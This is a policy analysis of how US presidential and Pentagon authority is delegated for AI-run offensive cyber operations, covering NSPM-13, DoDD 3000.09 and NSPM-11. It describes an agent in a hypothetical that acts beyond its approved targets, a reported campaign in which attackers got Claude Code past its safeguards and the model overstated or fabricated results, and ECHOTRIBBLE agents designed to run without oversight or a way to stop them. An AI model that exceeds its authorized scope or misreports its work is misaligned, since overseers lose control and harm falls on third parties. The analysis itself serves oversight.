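# Presidential delegation of authority for AI-run offensive cyber operations

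## Who may order a US offensive cyber operation

An offensive cyber operation aims to disrupt, degrade, manipulate or destroy someone else's computer systems or data. In the United States, the President has the authority to order one. U.S. Cyber Command conducts the military's share of these operations and answers to the President through the Secretary of Defense. (Executive documents have called that official the Secretary of War since September 2025, but statutes keep the old title.) The President can delegate authority by allowing a named subordinate to approve operations within stated bounds. The most important publicly known delegation is National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), a classified memorandum from 2018. Under it, the Secretary of Defense can approve certain cyber operations without asking the White House about each one.

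Public information suggests that NSPM-13 was written for operations that people plan and carry out step by step. AI systems can now select computers and act on them within seconds. Anyone who drafts, approves or oversees a delegation for such systems has to work out whether limits written for people will still be effective. Little of the rules' text has been published, and the public knows them mostly through speeches, Senate testimony, press reports and one well-known leak.

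### Espionage, defense and offense

A foreign military unit might use a server abroad to control malicious software inside American water utilities. If the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects intelligence from foreign communications, gets into the server and quietly copies its files, that is espionage. If technicians at a utility remove the malicious software, that is defense. If Cyber Command gets into the server and wipes it, that is an offensive operation.

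Details of offensive cyber operations seldom become public. Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's general counsel, described one operation in a March 2020 speech to military lawyers, which he later published as *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020). In Iraq in 2017, US forces used cyber and space tools to disrupt messages to and from the enemy's main headquarters. The enemy moved to backup sites that US forces had not known about, which exposed its whole command network to strikes with conventional weapons.

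Espionage and offensive cyber operations can begin with the same unauthorized entry. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), an August memorandum on using private firms against foreign cybercriminals, gives published definitions that separate them. A "cyber surveillance operation" is primarily for collecting information and is intended to stay undetected. A "cyber effects operation" results in manipulation, disruption, denial, degradation or destruction. Surveillance also includes gathering information for later effects operations, and even temporarily disrupting the system if the spying requires it and nobody intends physical effects or a loss of usability. Because the category depends on purpose and result, someone watching the first hour of an operation might be unable to tell which kind it was. These definitions bind only the cybercrime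 program, and any definitions in NSPM-13 are secret.

### From the President to the operators

By statute, the Secretary of Defense comes directly below the President in the chain of command, and the heads of the combatant commands, including Cyber Command, come below the Secretary. General Joshua Rudd, who took over Cyber Command in 2026, explained before his confirmation, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*, that messages from the President or the Secretary to the commander pass through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Chairman advises both but is outside the chain of command. The head of Cyber Command also directs the NSA, so in the example above, the officer who would wipe the server also runs the agency that may be reading it.

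An Assistant Secretary of Defense for Cyber Policy provides part of the civilian supervision within the Pentagon. Congress created the post to keep the growing cyber forces under civilian control. The teams under the commander are divided by task. The Cyber National Mission Force acts against foreign hackers who attack the United States. Other teams support regional commanders, and those that deploy abroad come under the tactical control of the local commander.

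Rudd wrote that the Cyber National Mission Force tracks attackers, evicts them from US networks and, "when directed by the President," imposes consequences on them. That wording allows for delegation, since a Secretary who approves an operation under NSPM-13 is using power that the President delegated.

Planners must send detailed plans up the chain of command before an order can come down. For the server abroad, they would write a concept of operations, the document used to decide on approval. It states the target (this server, in this country), the intended effect (out of action for three days, say) and the estimated risks, including collateral effects, meaning effects on systems or people other than the intended target. If the foreign unit rents space on a machine that also holds a clinic's records, the document should cover the risk to the clinic.

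Lawyers then go through the plan, and Ney listed what they ask:

- What is the military objective, and how does the operation contribute to it?
- Where is the target, and does the operation involve more than one location?
- What is the target system for, and how will operators get into it?
- What effects will they cause there, and how will those change the way the system works?
- Which people or processes will feel the change, and are civilians or public services likely to be among them?

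Legal analysis of an operation begins with whether it is properly authorized. According to Ney, Defense Department lawyers check it against the President's specific authorizations and against NSPM-13, which applies generally. Military and civilian lawyers at the tactical and operational levels, well below the general counsel, do most of this work.

Other agencies also have an interest in these operations, and checking with them is called deconfliction. The NSA might lose a source if a targeted server went offline. The State Department might be negotiating with the country hosting it, and the FBI might be using its contents to build a criminal case. For its cybercrime program, the White House listed federal law enforcement, the intelligence agencies and the departments of State, the Treasury, War and Justice as parties to deconflict with. It is not public whether NSPM-13 gives any of them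 a right to object or only a right to be notified.

If the approving official agrees, the commander receives an execute order, the written instruction to carry out the operation. The President or the Secretary can also use the order to settle which commander leads and which one supports. The operators then work within the approved scope, which covers targets, effects, places, duration and conditions.

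Congress has left much of the decision about who may order an offensive cyber operation to the executive branch. The U.S. Code section *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* provides that the Secretary of Defense conducts such operations "when appropriately authorized," and presidents have set the authorization procedure by directive.

### PPD-20 and NSPM-13

A presidential directive has the same legal effect as an executive order, but the White House does not have to publish it. It stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, unless its terms or a later directive end it. *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* (2025), a history kept by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, traces how two directives came to govern offensive operations.

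President Obama put Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) into effect in October 2012. Its text is public only because NSA leaker Edward Snowden gave it to *The Guardian*, which published it in June 2013. PPD-20 directed the government to identify targets of national importance where a cyberattack would offer a good balance of effectiveness and risk. It also required an agency to get approval from various other parts of the government before attacking. Any agency whose approval was required could delay an operation, and critics of the directive wanted to remove that feature most.

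President Trump's NSPM-13, formally titled *United States Cyber Operations Policy*, rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018. Its text has never been released or leaked. Ney came closest to an official description when he said the memorandum allows "the delegation of well-defined authorities" to the Secretary of Defense for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. By that description, the Secretary may approve operations only within set limits, which are classified, and has this authority because the operations need quick approval.

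Accounts from outside government differ somewhat from Ney's and from each other. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), describes NSPM-13 as delegating the Secretary's own military authorities so that Cyber Command could act with more agility. PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering "Unprecedented" Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*, a trade newsletter's short summary of press reporting, says that the Defense Department and Cyber Command both received the power to start operations without White House approval. These may be loose descriptions of one arrangement in which the Secretary decides, or the memorandum may let the Secretary delegate some approvals to the commander. Published text does not show which is the case, and the difference matters a great deal to an official drafting a new delegation.

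The argument for NSPM-13 is mainly about speed. Ney argued that the department had to develop, review and approve cyber operations at "warp-speed" because cyberspace and its threats change constantly and because US strategy called for continuous engagement outside American networks. According to EPIC, critics responded that easier approval could lead to reckless use of cyberweapons, fuel conflicts with foreign governments or sabotage the work of other agencies.

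The White House opened an interagency review under President Biden. According to PubKGroup, the National Security Council wanted the review because no other weapon system could be used outside combat without White House approval. I find this comparison less decisive than it sounds.

Ney noted that the vast majority of military cyber operations fall short of a use of force, and disabling a server for three days has little in common with launching a missile. But Ney also warned that the targeted state may see the same operation differently, and a White House would want to weigh that risk for itself.

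The White House has not published a result of the review. NSPM-13 evidently survived it in some form, because officials and reporters still treated it as the governing document in 2025. Katherine Sutton, the nominee for Assistant Secretary for Cyber Policy, said at her confirmation hearing that May that she would reassess NSPM-13 among other policies (The Record, *DOD cyber policy nominee vows to 'revaluate' offensive cyber guardrails*). *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (Nextgov/FCW, December 2025) cites four unnamed people who said the administration would re-examine NSPM-13 as it carried out its new cyber strategy, but cautioned that some of the plans might change.

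The strategy came out on March 6, 2026, and no replacement or amendment of NSPM-13 appears to have become public since. In August 2026, Wiley Rein's lawyers compared the new cybercrime memorandum with NSPM-13 without mentioning any successor. This is weak evidence that NSPM-13 is unchanged, because much of this field is secret and an amendment could be classified. At least one other memorandum from Trump's second term, NSPM-6, was still unpublished in October 2025.

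The 2018 NSPM-13 could be confused with any second-term memorandum numbered 13, which would be a different document, because Trump's second administration restarted the numbering at 1. By June 2026, it had reached the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026).

### What the approver knows in advance

Ney's questions show that the approval procedure relies on answers that can be written down beforehand. The planners know which system they mean to affect, what they mean to do to it and roughly when, and the approving official reads all this before agreeing. NSPM-13 moved certain approvals from the White House to the Pentagon, which changed who reads the plan and how long the review takes, but nothing public suggests that it changed what the plan must contain.

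The number of missions already strains this way of working. Rudd told lawmakers that Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, including defensive and support work, and expected to exceed that in 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026). That is about 22 a day. The administration also wants AI to do more of the work. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Katherine Sutton*, Sutton wrote that AI could speed up and expand many aspects of cyber operations, including finding vulnerabilities and ways into a target. *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short*, by Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the March 2026 strategy urges rapid adoption of AI agents for both network defense and disruption.

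An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking its own steps with tools. Suppose Cyber Command gives one the goal of cutting the foreign unit off from its malicious software in the water utilities. The agent disables the server named in the concept of operations, then finds that the unit has switched to a backup in a second country. It concludes that the backup serves the same purpose and disables it too. The planners had not known about the backup, so nobody had asked what else ran on it or whether the State Department objected to an operation in that country.

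Human operators run into surprises of this sort too, but they can stop and ask. An agent can also be built to stop and ask, but it would then lose the speed that made it attractive. Machine speed means a pace at which actions finish before a person could review each one. If an agent took one consequential step every two seconds, it would take 1,800 in an hour, while an officer who needed a minute to judge each step would get through 60.

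With a human in the loop, the officer must approve an action before the agent takes it. This largely preserves the approval procedure that Ney described, but the agent can act only as fast as the officer approves. With a human on the loop, the officer watches the operation and can stop it. The agent doesn't wait for approval, so the officer may learn about the backup server only after it is down.

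The Secretary could try to get around the problem by approving a kind of target, such as any server the unit uses to control this malicious software, instead of a named machine. The agent would then decide which machines fit the description. The central questions about delegating AI-run operations are whether existing authorities allow a President or a Secretary to approve an operation in that form, and who is responsible when the agent judges wrongly.

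## Identify which decisions the AI makes

An official who receives a proposal for an AI-run operation should first find out what the AI would decide. "An agent will carry out the operation" is too vague to approve. In the water utilities example, people chose only the first server, while the agent chose the second, along with the timing and the effect there. An official who saw the operation as one decision, to disable the unit's server, would not have noticed that they were delegating the other decisions to the agent.

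### Six decisions in one operation

An offensive operation involves at least six decisions, and each can stay with people or be delegated to an agent. The middle column of the table follows the planning procedure Ney described, though real operations are probably less orderly. The right-hand column assumes nobody has reserved the decision for a person.

| Decision | Operation that people plan | Operation that an agent runs |
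|---|---|---|
| Which system to enter | Planners name the machine, and the approving official reads about it | The agent looks for machines that fit a goal or description |
| Whether to move to another system | Operators follow the plan, or stop and ask | The agent moves if it judges that the next machine serves the goal |
| What effect to cause | Planners pick an effect, such as three days offline, and lawyers review it | The agent picks from whatever effects its tools can produce |
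| When to act | A commander sets the time | The agent acts as soon as it finds an opportunity |
| How far the operation may spread | Planners estimate collateral effects on systems they know about | The agent comes across systems that nobody has assessed |
| When to stop | An officer judges that the operation has succeeded or has become too risky | The agent judges whether it has reached its goal |

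Permission to move to other systems "where necessary" does not settle how far an agent may spread in total, including how many machines it may enter, in which countries, and who owns them. An agent could make fifty moves that each look reasonable and end up throughout the network of a hosting company with thousands of customers.

The timing of an operation matters mostly because it affects other agencies. If the FBI needs until Friday to copy evidence from the target server, a commander can schedule the operation for Saturday. If an AI agent acts whenever it finds an opening, the FBI doesn't know the date in advance and can't object to it.

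The decision to stop is easy to overlook because people generally stop when they have finished an operation. But an agent with the goal of cutting off the foreign unit would never finish if the unit set up a new server each time the agent disabled one. It could still be disabling servers months after the officials who approved the operation had moved on to other work.

It is fair to object that software has made some of these decisions for decades. The Morris Worm of 1988 copied itself onto thousands of computers, roughly a tenth of all those then on the internet, and nobody approved each copy. A worm of that kind follows rules that its author wrote, though, so a lawyer could read them before launch and ask what they would do on a clinic's machine. An AI agent examines what it finds on a system and works out a next step that may appear in nobody's instructions. Lawyers can read the instructions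 and testers can watch the agent in trials, but neither can read its later choices in advance. (Readable rules are no guarantee either. The Morris Worm spread much more aggressively than its author had intended.)

### Three degrees of autonomy

When AI assists, a person takes every action that affects a foreign system. The AI might look for weaknesses, sort intelligence or draft the concept of operations, but people formally make all six decisions.

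AI that acts on named targets starts with a machine that people have identified and works out how to reach and affect it. AI that finds its own targets starts with a goal or a description, such as "any server the unit uses to control this malicious software," and decides which machines fit. An agent is acting on named targets only if the approving official could list, before launch, the machines it will affect.

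The boundaries are less firm than these definitions suggest. In *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, Ceder (2026) reports that Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that an AI agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Ceder gives no details of the task or the agent's error rate, so the comparison is hard to evaluate. If it is roughly right, an officer has no practical way to redo the analysis before acting on it. When an officer approves a target recommended by that analysis, the officer formally makes the decision, but the AI has done most of the choosing.

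Naming the target has a different weakness, because it settles where the operation should end but may still leave the agent to choose every machine in between. Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant, told The Intercept that an agent may well hit its target but that its path is uncertain. He said the agent might, for example, pass through an American water utility where an adversary has set up its controls and take the utility down. His remark appears in *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of The Intercept's reporting.

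It therefore makes more sense to assign a degree of autonomy to each decision than to the whole system. The Secretary of Defense could let an agent choose its route but require an officer to approve the effect. The best-documented AI-run campaign so far divided the work in roughly this way.

### The campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025

In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organizations' systems. Anthropic assessed that the Chinese state sponsored the group, which had manipulated the tool to bypass its safeguards. The group targeted about 30 organizations and broke into some of them. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) lists the targets as large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

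In the campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and then stepped in at a few points. They approved the move from studying a target to breaking into it and the use of stolen login details to go further inside, and they made the final decision about which data to take.

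By the test above, the AI was acting on named targets. Its operators kept the decision to enter and at least some control over moving on, and handed over nearly everything in between. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* calls this the first known large campaign that an AI system primarily planned and executed. People could still have made the most important decisions, because the 80 to 90 percent figure measures how much of the work the AI did. For example, a person can approve the use of a stolen password in a few seconds, and the AI might then spend hours deciding where to try it.

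The approvals also depended on the accuracy of the information behind them. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that did not work. Such errors are a nuisance for an intelligence service, but an American officer who approved the destruction of a server based on a similar report could wipe the wrong one.

The campaign is good evidence that agents can handle the middle of an operation, but weaker evidence about offensive operations as the US government would define them, because the attackers were stealing information and apparently did not ask the AI to disable anything. Anthropic, the main source for what happened, also makes the tool. But there is some other evidence for the finding. *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack* (DiMolfetta, July 2026) reported that researchers had found AI being used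 to identify security flaws, generate commands and carry out parts of intrusions.

### How US forces use AI now

US commanders describe most of their current AI as assisting people or working under close supervision. Eubank said in October 2026 that all of Army Cyber Command's work with agents had a human in the loop, though a governance board within the command can decide to let an agent do a task alone. Task Force Lexington, one of the command's teams, has built agents for the jobs in a cyber protection team, which defends networks. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that the agents practice in an isolated environment before they work on the Army's network, and that people check and retrain them.

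Task Force Lexington's agents are for defense, but Army Cyber Command also uses AI to attack networks, as Ceder reported. The close supervision may not last. Eubank said that the command wants to reduce its guardrails incrementally, and that it bases them on what people have learned from operating, defending and attacking networks. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that, after a wargame with technology executives, the Army began considering a "risk continuum" policy that could give defensive agents more autonomy in wartime. A list of the AI's decisions could therefore become inaccurate after an official signs a delegation, either as the command reduces its guardrails or when a war begins.

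Cyber Command's chief AI officer at the time, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said in April 2026 that the command would "never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool," according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). That promise would still allow an agent to choose its own targets while a human on the loop monitors it and can intervene.

Novotny also argued that existing military rules cover the risk to civilians. If the command trained a model to hack an entire country, he said, it would know about the hospitals and schools beforehand. That answer is reasonable for buildings and networks on a list, but it works less well for a rented server that holds both a clinic's records and a foreign unit's software, because the clinic may go unnoticed until the agent is inside.

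Cyber Command is also building its systems so that operators can swap AI models, and Novotny said these could include an open-source model made in China. An official who approves "The agent decides whether to move" might therefore have a different model in mind from the one that makes the decision.

Spending plans suggest that AI will take on more of the work. Cyber Command requested $5 million for an effort called "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). These figures are requests and don't show what Congress has provided. The justification in the budget documents is that operators must process data, identify malicious activity and respond to threats faster than people could alone. The quoted passage could describe assistance, defense or an agent that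 strikes back.

Even insiders may have trouble finding out which decisions AI already makes. An unnamed command official told Matishak that AI projects were scattered across the organization and that everyone was doing their own "home brew" version. Other sources said Novotny's successor, Ronzelle Green, should bring the projects together. Until someone does, an official drafting a delegation can't assume a central list of agents exists.

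In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the White House committed to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" so as to "securely scale network defense and disruption." This is a public commitment to use agents for more than defense, since the August 2026 cybercrime memorandum counts disrupting someone else's system as a cyber effects operation. The strategy doesn't specify whether agents should assist people, act on named targets or find their own, and "securely" is too vague to show which of the six decisions to withhold from them.

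### ECHOTRIBBLE

ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army Cyber Command program for agents that move through networks and "neutralize" targets, is the clearest public sign that an American command wants agents to make more of these decisions. The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, which runs the program with the command's technology center, posted some of the program's documents on its website, and The Intercept obtained others.

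The program is at an early stage. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that companies submitted 65 proposals after an event in Georgia on June 24, 2026, and that five of them presented their ideas in October. The Army picked one on October 8 without naming the company. In its slides, the Army had planned a prototype for about November 23, about six months after the start of work. That date has probably slipped, because a statement of work and a contract were still to come when the Army made its choice.

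According to the public event page, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight." *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) quotes a question-and-answer document for contractors that describes the program as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Together these phrases nearly describe an offensive agent with no human in the loop, but they don't specify who makes each decision.

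People would apparently choose where the agent starts. Stanciuc describes a hypothetical case from the Army's slides in which the software starts on one laptop, searches the laptop's network, and tailors a new copy to each of three other devices, a tablet and two computers. Nobody in the example approves those three devices one by one, so the agent decides whether to move to each one.

It is less clear who picks the final target. The event summary describes a tool for "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets," which could mean that people identify the targets first, that the agent does, or that the agent only recognizes targets people have already described. Bot Mutiny's summary mentions "predefined triggers" that specify what the agents attack and where, and a requirement for "Self-Directed Behavior." If the triggers list particular machines, ECHOTRIBBLE would act on named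 targets. It would find its own targets if the triggers describe types of machine, and the approving official would then need to see the description as well as the goal.

The published material also does not indicate whether a person or the agent would choose the effect. According to the contractor document, neutralizing a threat could mean disabling it temporarily, disabling it completely or deleting it from the target. A lawyer working through Ney's questions would probably give different answers for an hour's outage and a permanent deletion.

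The documents, as reported, also include little about how the agents' spread would be limited or how they would be stopped. The agents are supposed to delete themselves when they finish, but the documents don't describe how an agent would determine that it had finished. To avoid detection, the agents would send little back to the Army. They are also supposed to work on "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to outside networks. A commander probably could not send a stop order to an agent inside such a system, so any limit on copies, time or damage would have to be built into the agent beforehand. Army Cyber Command did not answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage.

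This requirement is also the best argument for giving an agent so much freedom. If nobody can communicate with the agent inside an isolated network, either it makes the remaining decisions or the operation must rely on fixed instructions, which may fail when the network differs from what planners expected. Army officials also argue more broadly that adversaries are already using AI against the United States and that the technology is too powerful to leave unused.

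Critics doubt that current AI has the judgment for the job. William Marcellino, who studies military AI at the RAND Corporation, told The Intercept that today's AI lacks the broad knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognize a bad idea. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who founded a group that advocates a moratorium on AI development, called agents with a mandate to neutralize threats "incredibly dangerous." His general position makes that conclusion unsurprising, but the concern has some basis, since models from leading AI companies entered real organizations' systems during tests in 2026.

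Four days after the Army picked the ECHOTRIBBLE bid, Eubank said that all work has a human in the loop. This doesn't contradict the Army's choice, because he was describing current work and ECHOTRIBBLE is a system the Army wants built. An official can therefore infer little about a future system from a commander's description of current ones.

### Whether capability should trigger higher approval

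Researchers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, would decide how much scrutiny an operation needs based on how capable its AI is. In a Just Security article, they discuss "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" (HACCAs), which can run whole campaigns independently, at the level of the most sophisticated criminal and state hackers. To qualify, an agent must be able to carry out an operation that would now take roughly tens of experienced hackers several months and a budget of at least $1 million.

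The researchers think a complete ban would fail because states have strong incentives to use these systems. They propose that high-risk offensive operations with HACCAs require "executive-level authorization" and a written risk assessment. The article doesn't specify whether the Secretary's approval would be enough or the President's would be required. The researchers also want states to promise not to use these agents against nuclear command systems, and to affirm that existing norms against attacking critical infrastructure and civilians apply to the agents.

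An evaluator can test a system against a capability threshold before anyone proposes an operation. The threshold also directs senior officials' attention to the agents that could do the most damage. But the definition depends on how much human labor the AI could replace, and a much weaker agent could still make all six decisions. An agent that could replace only one day of a hacker's work would fall far below the minimum. If it were instructed to find and disable any server running a certain program, it could still choose the clinic's server within ten seconds.

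## Check whether existing authority covers those decisions

After listing the decisions an agent would make, an official needs to find legal authority for each one. The public texts offer only partial guidance. Congress has named the people who may order military cyber operations, but its statutes don't address who or what chooses the target machines. The Defense Department has a policy on weapons that select their own targets, but it exempts cyber capabilities. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update that policy, and no update appears to be public.

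### What Congress has authorized

Section 394 of title 10 lets the Secretary of Defense conduct cyber operations "when appropriately authorized" but doesn't define that phrase. Congress rewrote the section in August 2018, the same month as NSPM-13. Under the current text, authorized operations can take place short of hostilities, or where no hostilities are occurring, for purposes that include deterrence, counterterrorism and protecting US forces. Disabling a foreign unit's server in peacetime is therefore a kind of operation the Secretary may conduct when authorized. But under a rule of construction in the same section, none of this authorizes any specific operation. A drafter can cite section 394 for the Secretary's role but must still cite a separate authorization, such as NSPM-13.

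Section 394 has no provision on whether a person must choose each target or software may do so. Lawmakers in 2018 probably weren't thinking about the question.

Section 1642 of the 2019 defense authorization act is narrower and demands more of people. The "National Command Authority," a traditional term for the President and the Secretary of Defense, must first determine that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting "an active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" against the United States in cyberspace. It may then authorize the Secretary, acting through the head of Cyber Command, to take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" to disrupt, defeat and deter the attacks. (An official who cites "section 1642" should give the year, because defense acts of 2015, 2018 and 2019 each have a section 1642 about cyber operations.)

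If the unit inside the water utilities works for one of those four states, senior officials can make the first determination once, without an agent's involvement. Proportionality, however, depends on what happens to each machine, so an agent that finds a backup server and chooses permanent deletion over an hour's outage has made part of that judgment. An agent that follows the unit from machine to machine would also have to establish where each one is before acting, because on any ordinary reading a server in Virginia is outside "foreign cyberspace" even if a foreign unit rents it.

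Congress later added two related authorities. Since December 2022, the President has been able to authorize operations against any foreign power that the President finds is running such a campaign against the US government or critical infrastructure. A 2023 provision covers operations against Mexican criminal organizations that smuggle drugs, people or weapons across the southern border. Both provisions describe the adversary but let the executive branch choose which machines to use.

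### The boundary with covert action

Covert action is activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while concealing the US role. Under 50 U.S.C. 3093, the President must determine in a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the President can make the decision first and have the finding written within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve something that has already happened, so a President could not use one to authorize an AI agent's mistake afterward.

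Military cyber operations are usually exempt from this procedure, even when they are secret. The covert action statute excludes traditional military activities, and under section 394 a clandestine military cyber operation counts as one. To qualify, the operation must be authorized by the President or the Secretary and serve one of several purposes, such as defending against malicious cyber activity aimed at the United States.

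Wiping the server that controls the malicious software easily fits that definition. Acting against the backup in the second country serves the same defensive purpose, but it is less clear that anyone authorized the agent to do so. If the Secretary approved one named server, the approval does not appear to cover the backup. It does appear to cover it if the Secretary approved any server that the unit uses to control the software, provided the agent identified the backup correctly.

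Government lawyers could still argue that an operation outside the definition was a traditional military activity in the ordinary sense, and therefore not covert action, but they would lose the clear protection that Congress gave them in 2018. The argument would be hardest to make if the agent had chosen an unexpected effect. For example, the agent might stop the unit by disabling the bank that pays for the unit's servers. The Secretary would have approved a defensive operation against some computers, but the operation would have influenced economic conditions abroad.

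### Who can receive a delegation

Under 3 U.S.C. 301, the President can authorize the head of a department or agency, or another official whose appointment requires Senate confirmation, to perform functions the law gives the President. The statute therefore covers delegation to the Secretary of Defense but not to an AI agent. The President can attach conditions, revoke the delegation at any time, and remains responsible for what the official does.

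Section 301 doesn't govern every presidential delegation. It requires the President to publish a delegation in the Federal Register, and NSPM-13 is secret. The next section of the Code preserves any power to delegate that the President has without the statute, and a classified military delegation presumably rests on the President's constitutional role as commander in chief. A drafter therefore can't assume that section 301 lists everyone who may receive such authority.

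Section 301 also covers only delegation from the President to an official. For the next step, 10 U.S.C. 113 allows the Secretary to exercise powers "through, or with the aid of" Defense Department personnel or organizations. "Through" implies that someone else makes the decision for the Secretary, while "with the aid of" could describe help from a staff officer. Congress wrote the provision with people and offices in mind, and lawyers can argue over whether an officer who uses an AI agent still makes the decision.

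### The autonomous weapons directive and its cyber exclusion

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is the main public policy on weapons that choose their own targets. It mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" without giving a reason. Perhaps officials assumed that each cyber operation would get its own detailed approval, which was sensible while people still planned the operations step by step.

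Because of the exclusion, an agent for offensive cyber operations escapes several requirements that an autonomous drone may have to meet:

- Before formal development, two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon.
- Before forces receive it, the Vice Chairman and two under secretaries must approve it again, with the acquisition chief replacing the research chief.
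- If its algorithms, missions, operating environment or intended targets change substantially, it must go through both reviews again.
- Tests must provide enough confidence that it will stay within the time and area its commander intends, and that it will otherwise stop or ask an operator.

The last requirement would have caught the problem with the backup server. An agent that met it and was sent to attack one machine in one country would have had to stop or ask before acting in another country.

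The exclusion does leave some rules in place. The directive relies on separate department policies for legal reviews, and those policies apply whether or not the weapon is physical. The department's 2020 AI ethics principles also cover its AI capabilities in general. They require personnel to remain responsible for AI systems and to be able to deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Deactivating an agent would be difficult inside an isolated network, where the Army wants ECHOTRIBBLE to work. But the principles are broad and don't name an official who has to sign before the Army can send such an agent.

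The reviews that the excluded agents bypass may be a weaker safeguard than they seem. The deputy secretary of defense can waive either one "in cases of urgent military need," as Breaking Defense reported in 2023. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process, so outsiders have little basis for judging how demanding it is.

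Deleting the cyber exclusion might not bring every agent under senior review. The directive separately exempts autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, if they comply with the department's policy on non-lethal weapons. An agent that wipes servers arguably applies such force. Anyone who wants these agents reviewed would need to narrow that exemption too.

### NSPM-11

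President Trump signed NSPM-11, on AI in national security, on June 5, 2026. The memorandum replaced a Biden-era one and its associated guidance. It gave the Secretary until September 3 to update Directive 3000.09 and requires the Secretary to review the directive every year after that. According to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the update should ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities. The order doesn't mention cyberspace, so the Secretary could comply with it and keep the directive's exclusion of cyberspace.

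Two of the memorandum's definitions bear on cyber agents. "Chain of command" means the "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority passes to accomplish a lawful objective. Software is not an individual, so it cannot be part of this chain. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The national security agencies must ensure that all the AI they adopt is controllable, with no exception for cyber capabilities.

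This protection is weaker than it appears because the definition sets no deadline for monitoring or corrective action. An officer who reads the agent's records an hour later and corrects its instructions for next time has arguably monitored the agent and taken corrective action. By then, the agent could have disabled hundreds of servers.

The memorandum's language on accountability is also narrower than some summaries suggest, including the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, which describes it as placing accountability for AI use in the military chain of command. Under the text, commanders "remain responsible and accountable" for meeting the obligations in the same paragraph, which concern censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, and Americans' privacy and civil liberties. None of those obligations would cover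 a foreign clinic that loses its records, so a commander's responsibility for the clinic has to come from the law of war and ordinary military rules.

NSPM-11 also reduces AI companies' power over government systems. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. As The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out, a company could not withdraw its model on its own even if it had safety concerns about how the military was using it.

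This rule makes operational sense because if an officer approves an operation based on how an agent behaved in testing, and the company then quietly changes the model, the operation is no longer the one the officer approved. But the rule also removes a possible outside check. The Pentagon and Anthropic had already fought over such a check in early 2026. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the department took coercive action against the company after it refused to remove contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In January, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Under a contract with those terms, only the law limits what an agent may decide, and government lawyers will interpret that law.

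### Whether the exclusion survives

The September deadline passed with no public announcement of a new directive, and none appears to have followed by early December. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on a November 30 memo about the military's planned command for drones and other unmanned systems. According to the memo, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass the legislation the project needs. Vincent's report doesn't mention a reissued Directive 3000.09, but a one-page memo about deadlines wouldn't necessarily refer to one.

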